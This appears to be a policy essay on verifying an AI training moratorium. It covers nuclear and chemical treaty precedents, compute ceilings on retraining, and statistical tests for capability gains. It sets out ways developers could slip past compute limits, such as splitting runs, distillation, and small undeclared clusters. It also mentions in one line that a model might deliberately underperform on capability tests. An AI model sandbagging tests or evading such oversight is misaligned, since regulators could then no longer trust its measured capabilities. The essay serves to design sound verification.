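Péczeli and Goodwin compare the method to designing a suspension bridge. Engineers estimate the worst load the bridge will carry and the load at which it would fail, without loading a real one until it collapses. They leave a gap between the two loads that is larger than the combined uncertainty in the estimates. For a warhead, an important quantity is the yield of the first stage, which sets off the second. Suppose, in made-up units, that the second stage needs at least 5 and the first stage would deliver 8 in the worst case, with an uncertainty of 1 on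 each figure. The first stage might deliver only 7 and the second might need 6, which still leaves a margin of 1. Experiments and records of past explosions help scientists check the simulations behind such figures.

Scientists in the programme have found the causes of faults that explosive tests did not explain. One type of warhead failed a test badly during the Cold War. Its designers raised the yield and the warhead passed the next test, but they had not found the cause. Scientists identified and fixed it years later with stewardship tools. By 2019, officials had certified the stockpile for 23 years in a row without an explosive test.

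Some weapons scientists still doubt that stewardship can replace testing. Robert Barker of Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, told the Senate in 1997 that stewardship would never give the same confidence as testing. John Hopkins and David Sharp, both retired from Los Alamos, argued in 2018 that the scientific basis for assessing the weapons was eroding. Péczeli and Goodwin consider this a minority view, and a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences also found that the country could maintain its stockpile without explosive testing. The evidence favours the majority view, though many of the people vouching for the programme also worked on it, including Goodwin, who led Livermore's certification work.

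Experts also disagree about whether stewardship only preserves warhead design skills or also extends them. In 1997 Bruce Tarter, then Livermore's director, thought that an entirely new warhead probably could not be certified without tests. Hopkins has written that the knowledge needed to conduct a test has almost disappeared. On this view, stewardship slows the loss of some skills but cannot replace others.

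The opposing case starts with what scientists have learned from the programme. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said in 2015 that laboratory directors understood how the weapons work much better than their predecessors had during the testing era. In the mid-2000s, officials were confident they could field a newly designed warhead based on past tests without another explosion, but Congress stopped funding the project. After President Trump ordered nuclear testing in October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would be non-explosive and on "new systems", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

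Both sides have a point because a "new" design is a matter of degree. Paul Brown and Thomas Scheber, who studied the question at the weapons laboratories, classed a refurbished warhead as old and one with an untested nuclear explosive as new, but acknowledged a wide grey area in between. Stewardship seems to have extended design skill mainly near the designs that the United States had already tested. This was compatible with what several governments wanted from the treaty. The Acronym Institute reports that France, Britain and the United States refused to name curbing weapon development as an objective and accepted it only as a consequence. Supporters of an AI moratorium, by contrast, want to stop the development itself.

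### Permitted purposes for toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon starts with intended purpose. In the text published by the legal database PacLII, Article II counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Chlorine for treating drinking water is therefore legal, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army intends to fill shells with it.

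Because inspectors can't observe intentions, the definition also requires the types and quantities of chemicals, which they can check, to be consistent with the permitted purpose. The convention also sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into lists called schedules. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use. Any declared site that produces them is open to inspection. Chemicals in Schedule 2 have limited commercial uses, and inspection starts only above a certain quantity, such as 10 kilograms a year for the most tightly controlled group.

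The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a country to hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks. The annex also sets lower limits that depend on where the work takes place.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Ceiling | Declaration and inspection |
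|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Within the national total of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other approved facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The annex also limits the equipment at the small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A country must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens and report each year on what the facility made and plans to make. At the other declared facilities, inspectors check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

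Countries must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. For medical or diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, they can give notice at the time of transfer.

### Which rules carry over to AI

A ban on results is the hardest kind to apply to AI. Physicists can say whether a nuclear test became supercritical (k above 1), but AI capability has no equivalent threshold. A retrained model may be slightly better at programming and slightly worse at recalling facts, and testers can't always tell a small gain from chance. The nuclear powers still disagree about tests near a clear physical threshold, so an AI agreement that only bans "more capable" models would cause many more disputes.

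The tools used to train AI are also less distinctive than those used to make nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations have, whereas the chips that train an AI model also serve ordinary customers. The CTBT could leave preparation and design work alone because a country would probably still have to explode a radically new weapon to prove that it worked. A better training algorithm needs no comparable final step that outsiders could detect, and it may produce a more capable model in a run small enough to escape notice.

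A small-scale exemption like the convention's 100-gram tier would be riskier for AI, because a company can copy a model's weights onto thousands of machines in a few hours, whereas a laboratory has to make each additional gram of nerve agent. If the agreement tolerated accidental breaches, it would also have to specify whether a developer must lock away or delete a model that unexpectedly exceeds its capability limit. The model would still exist after the breach, whereas a nuclear explosion slightly above 150 kilotons is over at once.

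Pairing a purpose with a quantity still makes sense because inspectors can measure computation, even though weights are easy to copy. If a company normally needs 10^21 FLOP to train a model to refuse dangerous requests but applies to use 10^23 FLOP for that purpose, a regulator has good reason to ask what the rest is for. The check would be weaker than in chemistry, since a modest amount of reinforcement learning can raise capability substantially. The MIRI draft agreement has tiers somewhat like those in the table, with no approval needed below 10^22 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues base them on size rather than purpose.

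Declared sites would help, as they do in chemistry, because inspectors need to know where permitted work happens, what equipment is there and what the operator plans to do. Visits can also reveal what distant sensors miss. Kimball's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* includes a photograph of American officials answering outside experts' questions at the underground site, though a tour cannot replace having an inspector present during an experiment. A 180-day notice period would be far too long for a security fix, so an AI agreement would need something like the saxitoxin exception for small, urgent changes.

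The dispute over hydronuclear tests is a strong argument for defining contested terms in the treaty itself. In an AI treaty, these would include "retraining", "new model" and "more capable", each defined with worked examples that every party accepts. American officials had a reason to avoid a definition, since a precise one can exclude harmless work or leave an exploitable gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by keeping its ban separate from its lists of chemicals, called schedules. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not yet invented, while the schedules determine how closely inspectors watch. Countries can also update the schedules, and the existing declaration rules then apply to the new entries, according to a note by the convention's governing organisation (OPCW, 2020). An AI agreement could similarly ban any retraining meant to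 raise general capability and keep a separate, more easily amended list of methods that need approval or inspection.

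## Limiting retraining by the amount of computation

The simplest rule for retraining is a ceiling on FLOP. A regulator only has to check whether a run exceeds the ceiling, without judging the run's purpose or how good the resulting model will be. Drafters still have to choose the ceiling and decide which computation counts towards it. If they choose badly, the rule may block safety fixes or allow large capability gains.

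### The ceilings in the MIRI draft

The three ceilings that Scher and colleagues set apply differently to new and older models.

| Size of the run | New model | Model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Banned |
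| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Because all training of an older model counts as post-training, a company can't get the higher ceiling by calling its run additional pretraining. The draft is less clear about new models. Its definition of post-training also covers anything done to a new model after pretraining, but the notes, which the table follows, apply the 10^23 ceiling only to older models.

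Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24). They don't expect models trained below the ceiling with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and they want some margin in case methods improve. Nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and they consider a ceiling that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Arms control offers precedents for a limit below what countries already have, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

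Existing AI models are hard to scrap. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments can't stop people from using such models but can stop them from making large modifications. That is why older models need their own ceiling, but it isn't a reason to set the ceiling at 10^23 FLOP rather than, say, 3 × 10^22. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

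The 10^22 FLOP threshold is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach it, so nobody would cross it by accident. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring runs above the threshold would also show the treaty's technical body how much capability developers can get from a given amount of computation, and whether the ceilings need to change.

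### Estimating the size of a run

Two approximations, both standard in the field, are enough to estimate the size of most runs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads and writes. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also requires computing how to adjust the weights, which takes about 4 more FLOP per weight for each token. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the estimates should count only the active parameters. The estimates are a little low for very long texts because they leave out the computation needed to relate distant passages to each other.

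Suppose a company maintains a model with 100 billion active parameters. It might fine-tune the model's refusals on 200,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens in all. Training then takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. For 10 billion tokens of attempts, generation takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^21, for a total of 8 × 10^21. The total is the same whether the company rewards the model for helping users in distress or for solving olympiad problems.

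| Run on a model with 100 billion active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the 10^23 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tune | 200 million | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 billion | 8 × 10^21 | 8% |
| Largest fine-tune without approval | 17 billion | 10^22 | 10% |
| Largest permitted reinforcement learning run | 125 billion | 10^23 | 100% |
| Largest permitted fine-tune | 167 billion | 10^23 | 100% |

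Under the MIRI draft, neither the refusal fine-tune nor the reinforcement learning run would need approval. Ordinary safety work falls well below the ceilings, and so does a fair amount of training in mathematics.

The ceiling would have stopped some well-known capability work, such as the reinforcement learning DeepSeek applied to V3 to make its reasoning model R1. Ege Erdil estimated in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025) that this stage took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues' rounded totals, 3 × 10^24 for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, are consistent with that estimate. But R1 came from an early attempt at this kind of training, and a developer who has since learned which tasks improve a model most could make more progress with the same amount of computation.

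A fixed ceiling also restricts the largest models most, because they need more computation per token. 10^23 FLOP covers 17 billion tokens of fine-tuning for a model with a trillion active parameters, compared with 167 billion for one with 100 billion. That suits a moratorium, since the largest models are often the most capable, but it also leaves developers with the fewest training examples for fixing a serious fault in a very large model.

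The agreement has to say whether computation used to generate training data counts toward the limit. Suppose a company has its model write 10 billion tokens of solutions, then fine-tunes it on the best 1%. Generating the solutions takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP and the fine-tuning only 6 × 10^19, so counting only the fine-tuning would understate the total by a factor of 34. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. It lists reinforcement learning as an example, but the definition doesn't mention data that a model generated beforehand.

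The limit also needs a rule for number formats. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A company might therefore argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit one. The MIRI draft rules out this discount by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

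### What speaks for a limit on computation

A developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it, because it has to choose the model, prepare the data and reserve the chips. European law already relies on this. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold, which can be before training ends. The amount of computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to predict, since a model may write longer answers as it improves, but the developer can still agree to stop at a set number of FLOP.

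A limit on measured capability can be checked only after training, because testers need a finished model. A model may also deliberately do badly on a capability test, but it can't change how many operations its training took.

Inspectors can also check a FLOP figure against the hardware. An inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can calculate the maximum number of operations without seeing any trade secrets. A thousand H100s, for example, can't exceed 8.5 × 10^22 operations a day with 16-bit numbers, whatever model or data the company used. Scher and colleagues add that treaties often use numerical caps because they avoid disputes over the meaning of phrases like "significantly more capable".

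Even supporters of compute thresholds usually want them for a more modest purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using them to identify models that may be risky and need further evaluation and risk assessment, which would then inform the safeguards a developer needs. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. A threshold used this way can be crude, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by mistake faces only some paperwork and testing. Mistakes in both directions matter more in a moratorium, where the threshold determines whether a run may happen at all. It can ban a large safety run on size alone while allowing a small run that trains a model to attack computer networks.

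### How existing laws count later training

Legislators have already had to decide when retraining makes an existing model count as a new or more heavily regulated one, and their answers differ widely.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its "cumulative" training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to an explanatory recital quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, this total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Read literally, the recital may not cover fine-tuning a released model to refuse certain requests, because this happens after deployment and isn't meant to enhance capabilities.

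Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original. Developers often keep the original figure secret, so a company that can't find out or estimate it uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

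California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has no such fraction. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the original was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 and cost more than $10 million.

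Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15%. They wrote for a US executive order, since revoked, that didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. They take a published formula for how a model's prediction error falls as computation grows, and ask how much extra computation would produce a change large enough to distinguish from chance. They put that change at 2%. The formula gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more computation, which they round up. Fine-tuning would count once it passed 15% of the original computation, whether in one run or in several added together.

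The table applies each rule to a model that a developer originally trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Later training needed to trigger it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^23 in one run (0.2% of the original) | The run is illegal |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 7.5 × 10^24 in total (15%) | Fine-tuning counts towards the legal threshold |
| EU guidelines | 1.7 × 10^25 (one third) | The modifying company takes on a provider's duties |
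| SB 53 | 5 × 10^25 in total (100%) | The model comes under the law |

The percentages in the laws would allow far too much retraining if copied into a moratorium. Legislators chose them to decide who must file reports, and they had good reason to leave out small modifications, because no regulator could follow them all. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Hugging Face platform already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

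The formula behind the 15% figure also assumes that a developer is doing more of the same pretraining, an assumption that reasoning models have made outdated. Pistillo and Villalobos accept the view, common when they wrote, that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities, though a footnote mentions a fine-tuning method that produced large gains with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with computation equal to about 20% of V3's. This retraining would count under the 15% rule but not under the one-third rule, although R1 was clearly a much stronger reasoner than V3.

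A percentage limit would also give the largest retraining allowance to the models that took the most computation to build, which is the opposite of what a moratorium should do. A fixed limit in FLOP avoids this problem.

### Many small runs

Training has no natural division into runs, because developers save copies of a model throughout and can resume from any of them. One long run and ten short ones may produce exactly the same weights. The MIRI draft's articles limit each run but don't add up the runs on one model. On a literal reading, a developer could split R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP into 61 runs of just under 10^22 and never have to ask for approval. Inspectors would presumably object, but they would find little in the text to support their objection.

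The remedy is to count computation cumulatively. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (2025), give a method for doing this. Under this method, the total for a fine-tuned model includes the computation used to train the original model, fine-tune it and prepare the fine-tuning data. If another AI model produced the data, the computation used to train that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Discarded trial versions don't count.

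Aguirre designed the method for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on whole models. If it were applied directly to the MIRI draft's numbers, it would forbid all retraining of frontier models, since their totals were over the ceiling before the moratorium began. A limit on maintenance needs to count computation from zero at the reference version and add each later run. The total also has to carry over when weights are copied or merged. If a company makes two copies of a model, trains each up to the limit and then averages their weights, the computation used to train both copies should count toward the result's total.

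A cumulative ceiling of 10^23 operations would leave plenty of room for small repairs, since a company could run the refusal fine-tune on the model with 100 billion active parameters more than 800 times. Larger updates could exhaust the budget long before the end of a halt, which might last for decades. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If each had involved reinforcement learning on 10 billion tokens of attempts with a model of this size, the budget would have lasted two and a half years.

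If the agreement renewed a budget of 10^23 FLOP every year, the total over ten years would be 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to make R1 from V3. It might be better to set a small annual allowance and let developers request larger amounts. Unused allowance shouldn't carry over, because a regulator can assess needs such as repairing a newly discovered fault when they arise.

It is harder to decide whether the limit should count discarded trials. A company that trains 100 versions of a safety update and releases the best has used 100 times the computation that the released version needed. Counting every trial would lead companies to test fewer alternatives and release worse fixes, but counting none would let a company train 100 versions of a model to program better and keep the one that improved most. A separate, larger computation limit for trials would reduce both problems, provided the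 company had to delete the versions it didn't use.

### Distillation, expansion and longer answers

Some methods raise a model's capability with little training computation, or with computation that nobody counts. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training computation. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, reasoning training and distillation, which regulators' counts often leave out.

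In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, so a student trained with 10^24 FLOP might match a model that took 10^25. The estimate is rough. Some of their examples compare the sizes of the student and teacher rather than the computation used to train them. One set of experiments found a saving of 60%, while a small model called MiniMA took 50 times less computation than its teacher.

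Distillation lets many more people have a model close to the frontier. It doesn't usually advance the frontier, because a student model mostly learns to do what its teacher can already do, but there are exceptions. In an experiment with reinforcement learning agents, a student with several specialised teachers needed just over a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and went on to beat that agent's final score by 42%.

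Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either treat every student model as over the threshold if its teacher is, or lower the threshold tenfold for students. The first, stricter rule would also restrict safety work during a moratorium. Companies often have a large model write or label the examples for a refusal fine-tune or a small misuse classifier. If the large model's whole training counted, as it would under Aguirre's method, a classifier that took 10^19 FLOP to train would be recorded at 10^25 FLOP or more and banned. It would be more sensible to count only the computation the teacher uses to write the examples, and to apply the stricter rule only when the student is a general-purpose model.

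Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to an existing model and training the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this takes 20% to 76% less computation than training a model of the same size from scratch. With that reduction, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what normally takes between 1.25 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^24 FLOP for training the enlarged model if it counts as new, but only 10^23 if it counts as an older model. The treaty could settle which limit applies by counting any training that starts from earlier weights as retraining, however many new weights the developer adds.

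Developers can also use more inference in place of training. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training computation. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. They propose adding the equivalent amount to a model's training total when a developer substitutes inference for training, but admit that this would be hard to enforce. The expense gives some protection, because a developer pays for training once but pays for the extra inference on every answer.

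### Retraining outside monitored sites

The MIRI draft requires inspectors to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They conclude that people could use undeclared chips for runs that need no approval, but reaching the banned level with them would be somewhat impractical.

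For older models, the banned level is ten times lower. At the same speed, 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so anyone with half a million dollars of hardware and a downloaded model could break the retraining limit in under three months without operating a cluster that the draft requires them to declare. Repeating R1's reasoning stage on the same chips would take about 14 months.

In practice, the retraining would probably take longer. As Scher and colleagues say, it is optimistic to assume that chips run at half their maximum speed, and they usually work less efficiently while a model is generating its attempts. Memory is another obstacle. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 1,000 of those even at one byte per parameter. Training requires additional memory. The danger is greatest for mid-sized open models. The most capable closed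 models are safer from this kind of retraining as long as nobody steals their weights.

Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to be lowered to eight H100s, which would double the time to about 146 days. They expect small clusters to be much harder to find than large ones, and think finding them may become quite difficult below 100 chips. Lowering the retraining ceiling wouldn't help, because a cluster could then break it sooner. The agreement would have to rely more on chip sales records and whistleblowers to find small undeclared clusters.

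### Why the ceilings would have to fall

A fixed number of FLOP produces more capability as training methods improve. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like the one in SB 53, therefore misses several of the models it was meant to cover.

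Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew that conclusion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and therefore has more models between the two thresholds.

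David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. He also said that 10^25 is about 100 times below what leading frontier models use. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, at least for most of Anthropic's models, but the point about smaller companies still holds, because a lower threshold covers more developers who are far from the frontier.

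backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters, since unmonitored ones may soon be large enough to matter. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and guessed at 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. In Nesov's view the outcome depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Another commenter thought that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, which would shorten the time a pause could last. These are guesses by outsiders, but they do show how much a verification plan can depend on numbers that companies normally keep secret.

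Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem in the MIRI draft. They assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and warn that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually it would reach home computers, which they doubt anyone could monitor and don't think anyone should. If the draft's restrictions on research worked, the ceilings could stay where they are.

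Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. In such cases, the head of the technical body could lower a ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it.

Ordinary regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their thresholds. As the industry grows, more models cross any fixed threshold, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. If a moratorium copied its ceilings from ordinary law, they could rise along with those thresholds, so the moratorium needs its own procedure for revising them.

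Lowering the ceiling over time would eventually restrict maintenance. If the technical body cut the 10^23 FLOP ceiling to a third of its level every year, the third cut would ban the reinforcement learning run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP, and the seventh would ban the refusal fine-tune. Safety training might become more efficient, but not necessarily fast enough to stay under the ceiling. The agreement could instead keep a higher ceiling for retrained models that show no gain in capability, if testers can reliably detect such gains.

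## Testing whether a retrained model has become more capable

A no-gain rule lets a developer retrain a model as long as the new version is no more capable than the reference version. The developer could use a lot of computation trying to fix a persistent safety fault and still comply. The rule is difficult to apply because someone has to measure capability precisely enough to tell a small gain from none.

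AI companies already compare new models with old ones to judge whether the new ones are safe to release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry association's report on its members' practices, gives the example of a new model that scores consistently lower on biology tests than one the developer already considers safe to release. If the new model scores a little higher but is still far from dangerous, the developer may accept the increase. A regulator enforcing a halt has less freedom to accept small increases, because it has to catch them.

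### From reference version to decision

A no-gain test could have five steps:

1. **Record the reference version.** When the moratorium begins, the developer files a hash of the weights, and the regulator secures a working copy along with its system prompt, tools and settings. A list of old scores isn't enough, because testers will later need to run the old version on new tests.
2. **Choose the tests.** They should cover general ability as well as particular skills, such as AI research and cyberattacks.
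3. **Fix the margin.** No test can prove that a gain is exactly zero, so the agreement names the largest gain it tolerates, say 2 points, before anyone sees a result.
4. **Test both versions with equal effort.** Both get the same questions, tools, number of attempts and limit on answer length, and testers put the same amount of work into prompting each one.
5. **Decide.** The regulator approves the new version if the results rule out a gain above the margin and rejects it if they show one. If they do neither, testers ask more questions. After a rejection, the developer returns to the last approved version and locks away or deletes the new weights.

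If the last step requires evidence that there was no large gain, a developer whose model hasn't changed will want the most precise test available. An agreement that instead approved every version unless testers could show a gain would reward small, noisy tests. With 100 questions and scores near 60%, for example, testers who compare two separate scores would miss a true gain of 10 points about seven times in ten.

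### How many questions a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. A model that scores p on n questions might have scored somewhat differently on another sample, and the standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For two versions, A and B, with independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

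SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The measured difference between the original and retrained models' scores falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference about 95% of the time. With 500 questions and scores near 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points for each score and 3.1 points for the difference, so the scores must be about 6 points apart before testers can distinguish them. With 5,000 questions, a 2-point difference is enough.

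Small changes in a test score can be hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-5's SimpleQA accuracy fell 2 points after the October 2025 update, but two independent scores on a test of that size need to differ by about 2.2 points to be statistically significant.

Testers can detect smaller differences by comparing the versions question by question. Suppose both versions answer the same 500 questions. The reference version gets 300 right and the retrained one gets 315, a gain of 3 percentage points. Both are right or both are wrong on 445 questions, the reference version alone is right on 20, and the retrained version alone is right on 35. Only the last 55 questions contribute to the measured difference, and its standard error falls to 1.5 points, which makes the 3-point gain just large enough to detect. The table gives the smallest detectable difference when one answer in ten changes between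 right and wrong.

| Questions | Two independent scores | Same questions, compared one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |

Ruling out a gain takes more questions than these figures suggest, because an unchanged model will often score a little higher by luck. Testers would need about 12,600 questions with independent scores, or 2,600 with paired scores, to give an unchanged model a 90% chance of approval under a 2-point margin.

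These numbers are valid only if the questions are unrelated, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points for one model when the correct figure was 1.34.

Part of the noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for comparing test results, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, four attempts per question halve the variance of one model's score, though no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. Repeated attempts should help even more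 in a paired comparison of two similar versions, because mostly the same questions are hard for both and much of the difference between their scores is due to chance.

A regulator should also check that its capability tests detect real changes and don't report false ones. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how to do this for tests of changes in behaviour, such as a model's willingness to accept being shut down. Kaplan compared two samples of answers from one unchanged model and checked that the difference was close to zero. He then fine-tuned copies of two small open models on medical advice, raising the share of subtly harmful advice step by step, to learn how small a change the method could detect. A regulator could likewise fine-tune copies of an open model on increasing amounts of olympiad mathematics and see how much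 training it takes before the capability tests detect a change.

Using many tests also raises the chance of a false gain. If an unchanged model has a 2.5% chance of a false gain on each of 20 unrelated tests, it has a 40% chance of at least one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six open models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which model was better held up only after pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. Repeated submissions similarly raise the chance of passing by luck. A version whose true gain is exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so a developer who submits 20 such versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes. The agreement should therefore limit resubmissions or make the test stricter each time.

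### Gains that add up

Testers should compare every update with the reference version, even if they also compare it with the previous version. Suppose the margin is 2 points and each of ten updates raises the score by 1.5 points. If testers compare each update only with the previous version, all ten pass, and the final model scores 15 points above the reference version. If they also compare with the reference version, the second update fails because it scores 3 points higher.

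Commercial models have improved in steps like these. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an article by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, lists capability index scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7. With a margin of 8 points, each later model would have passed when compared with its immediate predecessor, with gains of 3 and 7 points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed when compared with 3.5, with a gain of 10.

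Comparing a retrained model with a fixed reference gets harder as updates accumulate, because the two versions disagree more often and pairing their answers removes less of the noise. Knowledge updates can also raise scores without improving reasoning. A model that has learned about 2029 will do better on questions about 2029, so the main tests should avoid recent facts.

### Broad indices

A capability index combines many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. A general index suits a rule about general capability, and it would be harder for a developer to manipulate than any one test.

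Capability indices also reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss misses. In oaoage's table, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. According to oaoage, Anthropic warns that the training data mix and evaluation format can change the loss figure, and that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

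However, an index can hide a large gain in one skill. If a regulator simply averaged 20 tests, a 20-point rise on a cyberattack test would raise the average by only one point. In a preliminary run, Jerry Kaplan saw no change in the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour, although two of them had clearly shifted. A no-gain rule therefore needs separate margins for the most dangerous skills as well as one for the index.

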